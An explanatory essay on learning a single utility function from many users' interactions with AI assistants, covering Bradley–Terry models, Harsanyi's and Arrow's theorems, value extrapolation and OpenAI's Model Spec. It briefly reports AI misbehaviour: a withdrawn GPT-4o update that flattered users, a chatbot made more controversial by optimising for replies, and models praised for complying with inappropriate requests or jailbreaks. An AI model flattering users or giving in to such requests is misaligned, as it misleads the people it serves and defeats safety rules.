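# Learning a Shared Utility Function from Many Users' Interactions with AI Assistants

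## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions from hundreds of millions of people, who show what they think of the answers by rating them, correcting them, asking again or giving up. One proposal for deciding how AI should behave is to combine this evidence into a single statistical estimate of what people value, then train AI to act on it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described a similar aim in September 2025. The broadcaster Tucker Carlson had suggested to him that the assumptions Altman grew up with would spread through ChatGPT to billions of people. According to a transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), Altman replied that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view". Fortune's report left out "or whatever", which makes the remark sound more settled than it was.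 Moments earlier, Altman had said "I don't want to say average" and had spoken of a collective moral view.

Taking Altman's remark literally would require turning people's views into scores to average them, on a scale that means the same thing for everyone. Someone would also have to choose the weights and the population, for which Altman named OpenAI's users for now and humanity eventually. Because he expects the view to change over time, the measurement would have to be ongoing. Finally, the assistant's behaviour would have to follow the result.

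OpenAI does not run ChatGPT this way. In the same interview, Altman described the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave, and said that he or the board could overrule the staff who write it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company revises the document partly based on what it learns about users' preferences. But the October 2026 revision, described in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is still a text written by people, now organized around five values.

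OpenAI has also tried to measure the public's view more directly. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some disagreements and set others aside. All of this evidence came from recruits judging prompts that OpenAI had selected, rather than from people's ordinary use of ChatGPT.

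So the weighted average is an aspiration, though Altman has held it for some time. In November 2023 he told journalists from TIME that AI "can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences", and one of them later published the remark in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* (Perrigo, 2024). A year later he offered a thought experiment, reported in *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'* (Confino, 2024), in which an AI talks to each person on Earth for a couple of hours about their values, admits that it cannot make everybody happy all the time, and looks for a consensus. But between these two statements, he said in Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in "uncomfortable" ways* (2024) that he expected future products to give different answers to different users, depending on their values and possibly their country. An assistant that adapts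 to each user has much less need of an average. The average would still matter for deciding how the assistant behaves when the user has expressed no wish, and where the limits of customisation lie.

### Where the idea comes from

The engineering half of the proposal predates ChatGPT. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI would probably consist of many services, each with a bounded task, rather than one agent with its own goals. Several parts of the report are relevant to the proposal and are easy to confuse with one another.

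Section 16 is about pooling experience. The maker of a self-driving car collects experience from the whole fleet, trains the software centrally and sends the improved version back to every car. If N machines contribute, gathering a given amount of experience takes 1/N of the time, and each machine's share of the training cost also falls to 1/N. Pooling can also reduce the need for human supervision. If a common situation needs human advice the first time it comes up, a million separate learners would need advice from a million people, while one person might be enough for learners that pool their experience. But the cars pool experience of a task where people mostly agree on what counts as success, such as avoiding collisions.

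In section 22, Drexler proposed using machine learning to build models that predict human approval and disapproval. The models would learn from existing text and video, including news, fiction, tweets, advice columns, sitcoms, legal codes and court records. He cited a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. Drexler would also add a crowd-sourced game in which participants try to "fool the AI" with hard cases. Section 22 does not discuss conversations with AI assistants. The resulting model would be one component of a larger system and would check plans before anyone carries them out. This check can catch a perverse plan with foreseeable results but miss a side effect that nobody predicted, because the model predicts whether people would approve of an event, not whether it will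 happen. Drexler also recognized that models for broad use would have to account for the diversity of preferences. He thought the criteria for approval might be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with wide effects on human affairs.

In section 23, on human guidance, Drexler briefly observed (23.8) that widely used services can learn from their successes and failures and from people's responses, including criticism and advice. One user's correction then improves every copy of the system, and each user runs into fewer errors that need correcting. This is the part of the report closest to the proposal. But Drexler was describing how to improve particular services, with the approval models supplying reasonable starting assumptions. He did not suggest fitting one utility function to humanity, and another passage in the report gives a reason for caution about doing so.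 DeepMind researchers who trained agents on many Atari games found that they could not scale the scores and add them up across games as if they measured one common quantity.

The idea of a single utility function has a different origin. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on AI alignment, considers an AI that maximises an explicit utility function, which its designers either write by hand or learn from data. More recent work provides methods for learning from many people at once. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a scheme in which people's devices compare preferences with one another. Each user's device trains a model to predict which of two answers its owner would choose, and a server combines these models without collecting the conversations. No single text seems to have founded the proposal as a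 whole. It is better understood as a family of proposals that all pool signals from many users but differ in where the signals come from, who pools them and how much authority the result has.

### From a signal to a trained assistant

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether her landlord can keep her deposit. Answer A quotes the relevant clause of the lease and explains what is uncertain. Answer B is a confident "no, he can't".

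Whatever she does next may be a preference signal, which is any user action that a developer takes as evidence of what the user prefers. If the screen shows both answers and she picks A, she has given explicit feedback, a signal given on purpose to rate an answer. A thumbs-up is also explicit feedback. If the screen shows only B and she replies "but the lease mentions cleaning costs", a developer may infer that B fell short. Feedback inferred this way, from a user's behaviour or wording, is called implicit feedback.

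The developer then has to correct the signals before counting them. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment (2026)* illustrates why with the example of copying an answer. A satisfied user may copy nothing, so the absence of a copy is poor evidence of failure. Users are also more likely to copy a draft letter to a landlord than a plain yes or no, however good the answer is, so a raw count of copies would reward the assistant for drafting letters that nobody had asked for. One remedy is to estimate how likely each kind of answer was to draw feedback at all, and to reweight the signals accordingly.

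Next comes the utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that are more preferred. Nobody observes these numbers. Developers infer them from choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

If A has a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of choices will go to A. With no gap it predicts an even split, and with a gap of 2 it predicts 88% for A. Fitting the model reverses this calculation. If 73 people in 100 choose A, the estimated gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is nearly 1. With thousands of answers, a computer searches for the set of utilities that makes the recorded choices most probable. Unlike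 a simple tally, the model can also predict choices between pairs nobody has compared. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than that of a third answer, C, then the gap between A and C is 2 and the model predicts that 88% of choices between them will go to A.

Adding 10 to every utility changes no prediction, so only the gaps between utilities are meaningful. The randomness of people's choices sets the unit for these gaps. *The Sign Estimator (2025)* sets out the standard account, in which each chooser perceives an answer's utility plus some random noise and takes whichever answer looks higher. The more the noise dominates, the closer choices come to coin flips and the smaller the fitted gap. A large gap therefore means that people choose consistently, not that they care very much. Nearly everyone would prefer a letter to the landlord without a spelling mistake, so the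 model would assign that preference a large gap even though the mistake matters little.

The tenant is one person, but the proposal concerns everyone, so someone has to combine the evidence from many users. The easiest way is a pooled estimate, in which the developer fits one utility function to many users' signals as if they all came from one person. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment (2025)* points out that prevalent methods typically do this. The developer could instead fit separate functions for people or groups and combine them by averaging or voting. Averaging raises the old problem of whether one person's utilities are comparable with another's. No rule for combining preferences is perfect, and *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on the subject, begins with the theorems that show this.

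The developer uses the estimated utility function to train the assistant. Because the developer cannot ask the public about every sentence an assistant might produce, it trains a reward model, which learns from preference signals to score the assistant's answers. In practice, the reward model is usually the estimated utility function itself, in the form of a neural network that can score answers no user has seen. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Meta has already tried it with signals from its own users.

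The retrained assistant gives different answers, people respond to those, and the cycle starts again. The estimate therefore affects what people see next and what evidence their responses provide, whereas an opinion poll mostly doesn't change the opinions it measures. If the assistant stops giving answers like A, users who come after the tenant will have no chance to choose them.

### The appeal and the difficulties

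The proposal's obvious attraction is the amount of data it could use. OpenAI's study of 1,000 people could have produced at most about 20,000 rankings of four answers each. Each ranking contains six pairwise comparisons, which makes at most about 120,000 comparisons in total. Altman says hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day. If one in a thousand of 100 million daily users left a rating, OpenAI would collect 100,000 ratings a day with no extra labelling work.

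The signals would also come from the people who use the system. Developers have mostly trained reward models on the judgements of hired labellers, or of an AI model substituting for them, and Wu and colleagues argue that these judgements may differ from users' preferences. A labeller comparing two answers about a deposit, for example, has no money at stake. Because people keep using the system, the estimate can also follow changes in what they want, whereas a labelled dataset records opinions from the time it was compiled.

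A large volume of data removes random error but not systematic error, however, so a biased signal from 100 million people yields a precise wrong answer. The signals from ordinary conversation are also sparse as well as noisy. *WildReward (2026)* examined 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In about 82% of cases, the user's next message expressed no opinion of the answer. Another 17% contained criticism, and 1% contained praise. Some of the criticism was undeserved, as when users complained after a model rightly refused a sensitive request. If a developer took every complaint at face value, training would teach the model to stop refusing such requests.

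Disagreement is harder, because it would remain even if every signal were free of noise. The 73% could mean that all users mildly prefer A and waver at random, or that 73% of them always want A and 27% always want B. If each person chooses once, the data are the same in both cases, and so is the Bradley–Terry model's estimated gap of 1. Yet in the second case, if the assistant always gives A, more than a quarter of users get the answer they would reject every time. Researchers call such lasting differences heterogeneity, and *The Sign Estimator* starts from the fact that the standard model leaves them out.

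Carlson pressed Altman on this, saying that humanity's preferences are very different from those of middle America and asking whether Altman would be comfortable with an AI that opposed gay marriage, as Carlson said most Africans do. "There's a version of that," Altman answered, and he defended users' freedom to hold their own views without the AI telling them that they are immoral. That is a reasonable defence of letting people differ, but it leaves open what the weighted average should be and why anyone would need one.

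The remaining difficulty is that people's choices may be poor evidence of what they value. Altman himself moved, within a few sentences, from humanity's "moral view" to "the preferences of humanity", as though they were the same. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment (2024)* argues that the dominant approach in both the theory and the practice of alignment defines values as preferences, sometimes openly and sometimes under the name of "reward" or "utility". IEAI (2026), a research brief from a Munich institute for AI ethics, notes that economists have long used the link between satisfying people's preferences and what is good for them to describe how people consume goods and services. The link is weaker for advice. Our tenant may well prefer the confident "no, he can't" because she hoped to hear it, and then lose her deposit. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o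 update that had made the model too eager to flatter.

Slower, more deliberate feedback helps only up to a point. Participants in OpenAI's study ranked answers carefully and explained their reasons, but they judged each case in isolation and did not weigh principles against each other. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the results, they had to add considerations that the rankings could not contain. For example, a permissive rule might make mass manipulation possible, but someone rating a single political message cannot see what effect ten million of them would have.

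## Deciding what the estimate should stand for

Software can fit a utility function to any set of clicks, but even with a hundred million signals, the result doesn't show whether it measures what the developer intended. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand whose preferences count, what those preferences are about, and whether to estimate what people choose today or what they would choose if they knew more or had thought longer.

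### Whose preferences, and about what

A company has signals only from its assistant's users, so they are the obvious population for the estimate to represent. But that choice leaves out the tenant's landlord, who also has a stake in the answer about her deposit and may never have opened the app. Counting everyone would include him, but the developer would have no data about him.

The estimate also doesn't have to count everyone included equally. On judgements about harm, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers might favour the people most harmed, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. If most raters do not notice a certain kind of slur, counting all raters equally will teach the model that the slur is harmless.

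People rate answers, but the proposal's goals concern outcomes. When the tenant picks a paragraph, she is comparing pieces of text, not a world where she recovers her deposit with one where she loses it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe most such ratings as judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind", such as how well a response followed the instructions, and they doubt that models of these judgements will generalise to other contexts. If a developer asks users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes, their answers are decent evidence about enjoyment but poor evidence about what they think a model should do once they consider the writers.

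The estimate could also stand for different kinds of preference. Today the tenant likes the confident "no, he can't". If she had read the cleaning clause in her lease, she would prefer the answer that quotes it, so her informed preference differs from her present choice. On reflection, she might also decide that she wants an assistant that gives her bad news even when she would rather not hear it. She could endorse that value and still click on the flattering answer.

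*Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that preferences come in layers and that it is unclear which layer should have authority. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that RLHF, a standard training method, treats all feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

### Two meanings of "converge"

These choices remain necessary however much data we collect. The claim that the estimate would converge on what humanity wants is ambiguous, because "converge" can mean two things.

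In statistics, an estimator converges when it settles on a fixed value as the amount of data grows. Suppose again that 73% of choices go to answer A, which gives an estimated gap of about 1. The margin of error on that gap is about ±0.44 with 100 independent choices and about ±0.004 with a million. By then the estimate has converged, even though 27% of the choices still go to B.

Users' preferences converge only when something changes in the users or in what they know, and collecting more of their clicks changes neither. If 27% of users always want B, more data will just measure that share more precisely. The estimator settles on a value that depends on the population, the model and the mix of questions, whether or not any user shares it.

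A widely used assistant could create some agreement among its users by influencing them, but this would be a strange sort of success. *Constructive Alignment* notes that if the only test is whether expressed preferences are satisfied, a system that respects people's agency can score no better than one that changes what they want until they are satisfied.

### Agreement at a higher level

A more interesting hope is that people already agree at a level their choices do not show. *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, an online essay on AI alignment, illustrates this with a pizza lover who hates seafood and a seafood lover who hates pizza. They disagree about dinner, but both want tasty food. The essay hypothesizes that most people's preferences will turn out to be the same if we describe them abstractly enough, moving from dishes to food to something like human flourishing. It offers modest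 support by arguing that abstract descriptions distinguish fewer states of the world, so some preferences that conflict in detail must become identical when restated abstractly.

In the discussion below the essay, its author gives a small model. The world can be in one of six states, a to f. The first three count as the abstract state x, and the last three as y. One person ranks a above b above c, the other ranks c above b above a, and both think d, e and f are far worse. In terms of the abstract states, both prefer x to y.

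A commenter replied that this gains less than it seems to, since nobody lives in x. Somebody still has to pick a, b or c, and the two people still disagree about which. The author answered that both would be happy enough with any of the three, even one drawn at random. The commenter then gave a counterexample in which a is the best world for a human, c is the best world for a flatworm, and b is the world as it is. The human would hardly be content with c just because d would have been worse.

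The commenter has the stronger argument in this exchange, though the abstract agreement is useful. It rules out d, e and f, and a developer could use it to forbid behaviour that nearly everyone would hate. It also works well where each person can have a separate version, as with dinner or the length of an assistant's answers. But an assistant has to produce particular sentences. Everyone wants "fair" answers about abortion, but a developer cannot tell from this which sentences are fair, because people who agree on the word apply it to different answers. The essay presents the convergence of values as a hypothesis, and a developer cannot assume it when making a pooled estimate.

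### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

If people do not agree, someone has to combine their preferences. The usual justification for adding them up is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out the version that AI researchers use, which has four premises:

- Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Roughly, the person can rank all outcomes and all gambles over outcomes, without cycles, and ranks gambles consistently as their probabilities change. A utility function can then represent the preferences, with the value of a gamble equal to its expected utility.
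- The AI's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If everyone prefers one prospect to another, so does the AI.
- Everyone holds the same beliefs about how likely things are.

Given these premises, the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The reason is roughly that everyone, including the AI, values a coin flip between two outcomes at the average of the outcomes' values. A rule that averages in this way and respects unanimity must be a weighted sum of the users' utilities.

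The premise about beliefs is easy to overlook. The tenant and her landlord might both prefer court to a settlement because each expects to win. At least one of them is mistaken, so it is not obvious that an AI should defer to their unanimous preference. The first premise is also doubtful, since people often cannot rank two options at all, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this premise as a general account of human values.

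Even if all its premises hold, the theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose a developer must choose either short answers (X) or full explanations (Y) as the default for all users. Ana gains 0.6 from X over Y, and Ben loses 0.4. With equal weights, the sum is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which favours X. If we double every number on Ben's scale, he loses 0.8 and the sum is −0.2, which favours Y. Doubling his scale has the same effect as doubling his weight, but it changes none of his choices, including those between gambles, because a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function has no natural unit.

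Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining someone who chooses for society with an equal chance of being any of its members. He concluded that this person should maximise the unweighted average of the members' utilities. But an average of Ana's and Ben's utilities is meaningless unless both are measured on a common scale, so the argument assumes a way of comparing utilities between people without providing one.

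Behaviour may not provide the scale, because people can make the same choices even when one has much more at stake. One commenter on the utopia essay describes two people who both prefer vanilla to chocolate and would climb the same number of stairs to get it. Their choices match exactly, although one feels strongly about everything, including stairs, and the other is fairly calm about both the ice cream and the climb. Another commenter imagines a game that either gives one player ice cream and stabs the other, or does neither. If neither player cares about the other, their choices have the same structure, because each simply prefers one result to the other.

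People can sometimes compare utilities across persons. Everyone can tell who has more at stake in the ice cream game. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a more ordinary case, in which one person's dislike of wearing a mask counts for less than another's wish to avoid severe illness. People make these comparisons using what they know about pain and illness, and they need a moral reason to base a decision on those comparisons, but a log of choices contains neither that knowledge nor that reason.

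### How a pooled model sets the weights anyway

A developer who fits a pooled Bradley–Terry model never has to enter a weight for Ana or Ben, which can give the impression that the problem has gone away. In fact the model settles it by an assumption about noise. Written out for person i, with a parameter β for how consistently that person chooses, the model is:

$$P_i(X \succ Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_i\,(u_i(X) - u_i(Y))}}$$

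The data identify only the product of β and the utility gap, so a large fitted gap need not mean that anyone cares very much. The standard pooled model sets β to 1 for everyone, so it treats any difference in consistency as a difference in how much people care.

Suppose instead that Ana and Ben care equally, with a true gap of 1 in opposite directions, so adding their true utilities would give a tie. Ana reads both answers closely, so her β is 2, and she picks X 88% of the time. Ben rates answers on a crowded bus, so his β is 0.5, and he picks Y only 62% of the time. If each makes the same number of choices, X receives 63% of the total, and the pooled model estimates a gap of about 0.5 in favour of X because Ben was distracted.

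The people who lose influence this way may be tired, reading in a second language, or facing a question they find hard because it matters to them. A developer could estimate each person's consistency separately, but would first have to set each person's utility scale by other means.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

One way to avoid comparing scales is to use only rankings, as elections do. But the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem in 1951 showing that this approach has limits. He proved that with at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule can turn every combination of individual rankings into a complete and consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group must too. The group's ranking of X and Y must depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. And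 no single voter may dictate the result.

Utility data relax Arrow's assumption that the rule can use only rankings. A sum of utilities on a fixed common scale meets his other conditions, since the totals for X and Y do not depend on anyone's opinion of a third option. But the economist Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility returns if each person's scale can be stretched separately without changing the result. The sum avoids the impossibility because it compares utilities between people, and the choices do not provide the information needed for that comparison.

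A natural shortcut is to rescale everyone's utilities so that each person's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. Suppose Ana's and Ben's menu also includes Z, an assistant that gives no advice, and both rank it last. If W, an assistant that only links to official websites, then replaces Z, both rank W last. Ana dislikes W as much as Z, but Ben minds W less than Z, so the gap between X and Y takes up more of his scale than before.

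| Last-ranked option | Ana's scores for X and Y | Ben's scores for X and Y | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 1 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| W | 1 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Replacing one option that nobody wants with another has reversed the decision between X and Y, which the independence condition forbids. The utopia essay suggests multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them, so that one person with enormous utilities cannot outweigh everyone else. Multiplication removes the problem of units, since doubling Ben's scores doubles both products. But the winner can then depend on where zero is set. X beats Y by 0.6 to 0.4 with Z at zero, but loses by 0.2 to 0.4 with W at zero. Multiplication also departs from Harsanyi's sum, so anyone who adopts it has to give up one of his premises.

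### Constructing or extrapolating a person's values

So far Ana and Ben have each had a utility function, but real people may not have one. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, described a programme for constructing one.

Armstrong started from a result he had helped to prove, that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both what a person wants and how rational the person is. If the tenant picks the confident answer, she may have wanted reassurance and chosen well, or wanted accuracy and chosen badly. Favouring the simpler explanation does not solve the problem, since it does not even rule out the theory that she is trying to get the opposite of what she wants. Any method that learns from choices therefore has to assume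 something about mistakes, and the Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose correctly more often than not.

Armstrong proposed starting from people's mental models instead. Someone who thinks about going to the cinema and would rather a friend came along is using a small mental model that contains the film, the two people and almost nothing else. Armstrong called a preference of this kind a partial preference. His programme would collect many partial preferences and combine them. By default, it would add up preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. It would combine preferences about oneself, such as wanting to believe only what is true, in a way that avoids leaving any of them badly unsatisfied. A person's preferences about their own preferences could override these defaults.

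He wanted the result to be a utility function because he thought that would make it stable. He thought agents whose preferences do not fit a utility function lose value pointlessly and come under pressure to change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, however, that agents can be rational without having preferences that fit a single utility function.

Armstrong says the hardest problem is that values are "underdefined". If a dubious politician wins an election and begins to act like an autocrat, people may have views about tyranny and about respecting elections, but no settled view about a case that is partly both. Any procedure that returns an answer here creates a preference as much as it finds one. Armstrong's response was to avoid futures so strange that our moral categories break down. That is prudent, but it does not help with new situations that arise anyway. The programme also covers only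 one person at a time, so even if it worked perfectly for Ana and for Ben, it would not determine how much weight to give each of them.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a more idealised target called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown closer to the people they wished to be, then act on those wishes where they agreed. The proposal depends on people converging in the second sense, but only under idealised conditions, so today's data cannot confirm it and disagreement in that data does not refute it.

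Armstrong doubted that this kind of idealisation is safe. In the interview he criticised reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by revising their preferences until they are consistent and the person endorses them all. He said that very simple preferences reach it easily, so pushing for consistency also favours simplicity and may remove valuable preferences. If many different minds end up in the same place, he took that as a sign that the process has discarded most of their original preferences. A defender of extrapolation would welcome the same result, because we would expect it if the discarded details were mistakes. The two sides disagree about whether those details are errors or values, and extrapolation cannot settle this because every method of extrapolating already depends on an answer.

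Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise another difficulty. It makes sense to prefer someone's later view when they changed their mind because they learned facts, but preferences also change through drift or adaptation to hardship, which leaves the later preference no better informed than the earlier one. *Position* (2026), a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, avoids extrapolation by naming what people would want from AI on reflection, such as accuracy rather than flattery. Few would object to that example, but its writers decide what goes on a list of this kind, so the list is closer to a set of rules than to an estimate.

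### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the target should be rules. They propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people affected. Preferences would serve as evidence about those standards rather than as the target. They argue that much current practice already works this way, whatever practitioners call it, since a labeller who marks an answer as harmful is applying a standard of harmlessness rather than reporting a personal wish.

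For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would not pretend to know which option is best when the user faces a hard choice. It would respect the user's values even where they conflict with the current request, and it would refuse to harm others. On this account, the tenant gets the answer that quotes her lease, whatever she clicks on, because a competent adviser owes her that answer. The assistant would still learn her preferences to help her. Numerical scores are still considered reasonable on this account for bounded tasks like travel planning or maths homework, where people are willing to trade one consideration against another.

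People also disagree about norms, which the paper addresses in several ways. People can run separate systems without having to agree if those systems hardly affect outsiders. For systems that do affect outsiders, developers could use norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Agreeing on a few constraints should also be easier than agreeing on one scale for ranking every outcome.

I find the last of these answers persuasive, at least for minimum standards, because Ana and Ben can both accept a rule against inventing legal clauses without comparing their utilities. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is weaker because someone has to predict what people would agree to, which brings back much of the difficulty of extrapolated volition. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes the more cautious position that role-based standards may override preferences in some circumstances, which still have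 to be decided.

### OpenAI's written principles

OpenAI's Model Spec is the nearest thing in practice to a set of norms for a role, though the company writes it and the people affected do not negotiate it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that its models should instead follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. If they pursued the goal on their own, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The company also argues that even a very intelligent model could not work out the right behaviour from a goal like "be helpful and safe", because intelligence does not determine how to trade one value against another. Harsanyi's theorem has the same problem, since it does not determine how much weight each person's utility should get.

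OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec also takes a position on reflection. OpenAI says more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgement where instructions don't cover a case. But in the new text, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. This clearly departs from extrapolated volition, because the model may help a person reflect but may not do the reflecting for them.

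User preferences keep a limited role in the revised Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision removes most of the detailed guidance on style and lets style adapt to what people like. The revision protects objectivity more strongly. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model should not infer that request from what the user seems to want to hear. A thousand thumbs-up for flattery would therefore not count as a request for it. A pooled estimate does not distinguish between what users request and what they seem to like unless a developer adds that distinction.

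None of this removes the trade-offs. Mowshowitz observes that the five values often conflict, and his main complaint is that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach anything about hard cases. The staff who write and approve the text still use their own judgement to weigh the values against each other. Outsiders can at least read the text and object, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes. But they cannot tell from the text how ChatGPT will behave, because OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow it.

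## Choosing signals and reading them from conversations

The evidence has to come from what users do, whatever the developer wants the estimate to represent. These signals differ in how often they occur, and the most common ones tend to be the hardest to interpret. They also differ in what besides preference could explain them and in whether they can show that an answer was wrong and not just badly phrased.

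### Choices and ratings

A choice between two answers suits the Bradley–Terry model best, because the user compares answers to the same question. But users can only choose when the interface shows them two answers, so the company decides how common this signal is. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, users rank answers from two anonymous models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) notes that people visit the site to evaluate models, and that conversations there are shorter than everyday ones and contain more ill-defined tasks. A choice also doesn't show why the user made it. If the tenant picks the answer that quotes her lease, she may have checked the clause or just liked the layout.

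Users can rate a single answer without comparing it to another. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes ChatGPT's feedback interface in May 2023. Users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a comment, and tick boxes based on whether the answer was helpful, honest and harmless. If they asked for a new answer, ChatGPT asked whether it was better, worse or the same. A thumbs-down alone could mean that the answer was false, too long or a refusal. Comments can address the answer's content. For example, OpenAI used reports of false answers, along with other labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than GPT-3.5. Emoji reactions, such as the Love reactions Meta has used in training, are more informative about tone than content, since users might give a heart to a kind answer as well as a correct one.

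Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that ChatGPT's design encourages quick, individual comments on performance and discourages discussion among users. The tenant can use these buttons to report a false statement about deposits, but she and her landlord cannot use them to discuss whether ChatGPT should be advising either of them.

### Staying, leaving and undoing

After every answer, the user either writes again or doesn't, so this signal is always available. Early evidence on optimising for it comes from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta released for social conversation. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million of its messages and the users' replies to train classifiers for several signals. Each classifier predicted whether a message would produce a particular signal. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate messages at each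 turn, and the classifier picked the highest-scoring one. Crowdworkers compared these picks with the original bot's messages, and a language model checked them for unwanted behaviour.

| What the classifier predicted | Lead over the original bot | Controversial messages | Unfriendly messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| The user replies | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
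| The user writes at least 5 words, with positive sentiment | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
| The user writes at least 5 words, with joy | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

The lead is the percentage of comparisons the new messages won minus the percentage the original bot won. Only the leads for 20-word replies and for joy were significant at the 5% level. Selecting for any reply made the bot more controversial without making people like it more, possibly because provoked users write back. Selecting for long replies gave the largest lead but also more unfriendly messages, which a developer who looked only at the crowdworkers' preferences would have missed. Selecting for joy did well on both the crowdworkers' preferences and the bot's behavior, although Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy may also mean avoiding serious subjects such as injustice.

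The end of a conversation is just as ambiguous. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that users often end a conversation once they are satisfied. But users also leave when they give up, and the record looks the same in both cases.

Users give another behavioural signal when they accept or undo the work of agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks such as editing files. How often they do so depends on how much the agent does and how often it asks for approval. Someone who undoes a change has usually seen its result, so the signal can reflect the substance of the work. But people also undo good work when their plans change, and accept bad work they haven't inspected. When users edit the agent's work themselves, the edit is more informative than an undo because it shows what they wanted instead. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work that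 learned from users' edits, but note that most methods for collecting feedback after deployment work only for particular kinds of task.

### What users write next

Rephrased requests and written corrections contain more information, but estimates of how common they are vary widely. Jin and colleagues used a language model to classify messages in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Of the messages after the first in each conversation, about 36% were new attempts at the same task with some feedback, 7% repeated a request without feedback, 2% contained praise and 55% were new requests. *WildReward* found that only 18% of WildChat follow-ups expressed an opinion of the answer. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages.

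Much of this difference probably comes from the definitions. Jin and colleagues count some follow-up questions on the same subject as implicit feedback, while *WildReward*'s instructions treat them as neutral unless the user shows a clear attitude. Even with shared guidelines, two members of Liu's team agreed well but not perfectly on whether a message was feedback (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-4o-mini, the small model they used for automatic labelling, found only 36% of the feedback people marked.

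All of these messages are ambiguous. A user may rephrase because the answer missed the point or because the question was unclear, and a user's correction may itself be wrong. Praise is rare and sometimes misleading. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise models for going along with inappropriate requests. In the Chatbot Arena data, many of these requests were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules.

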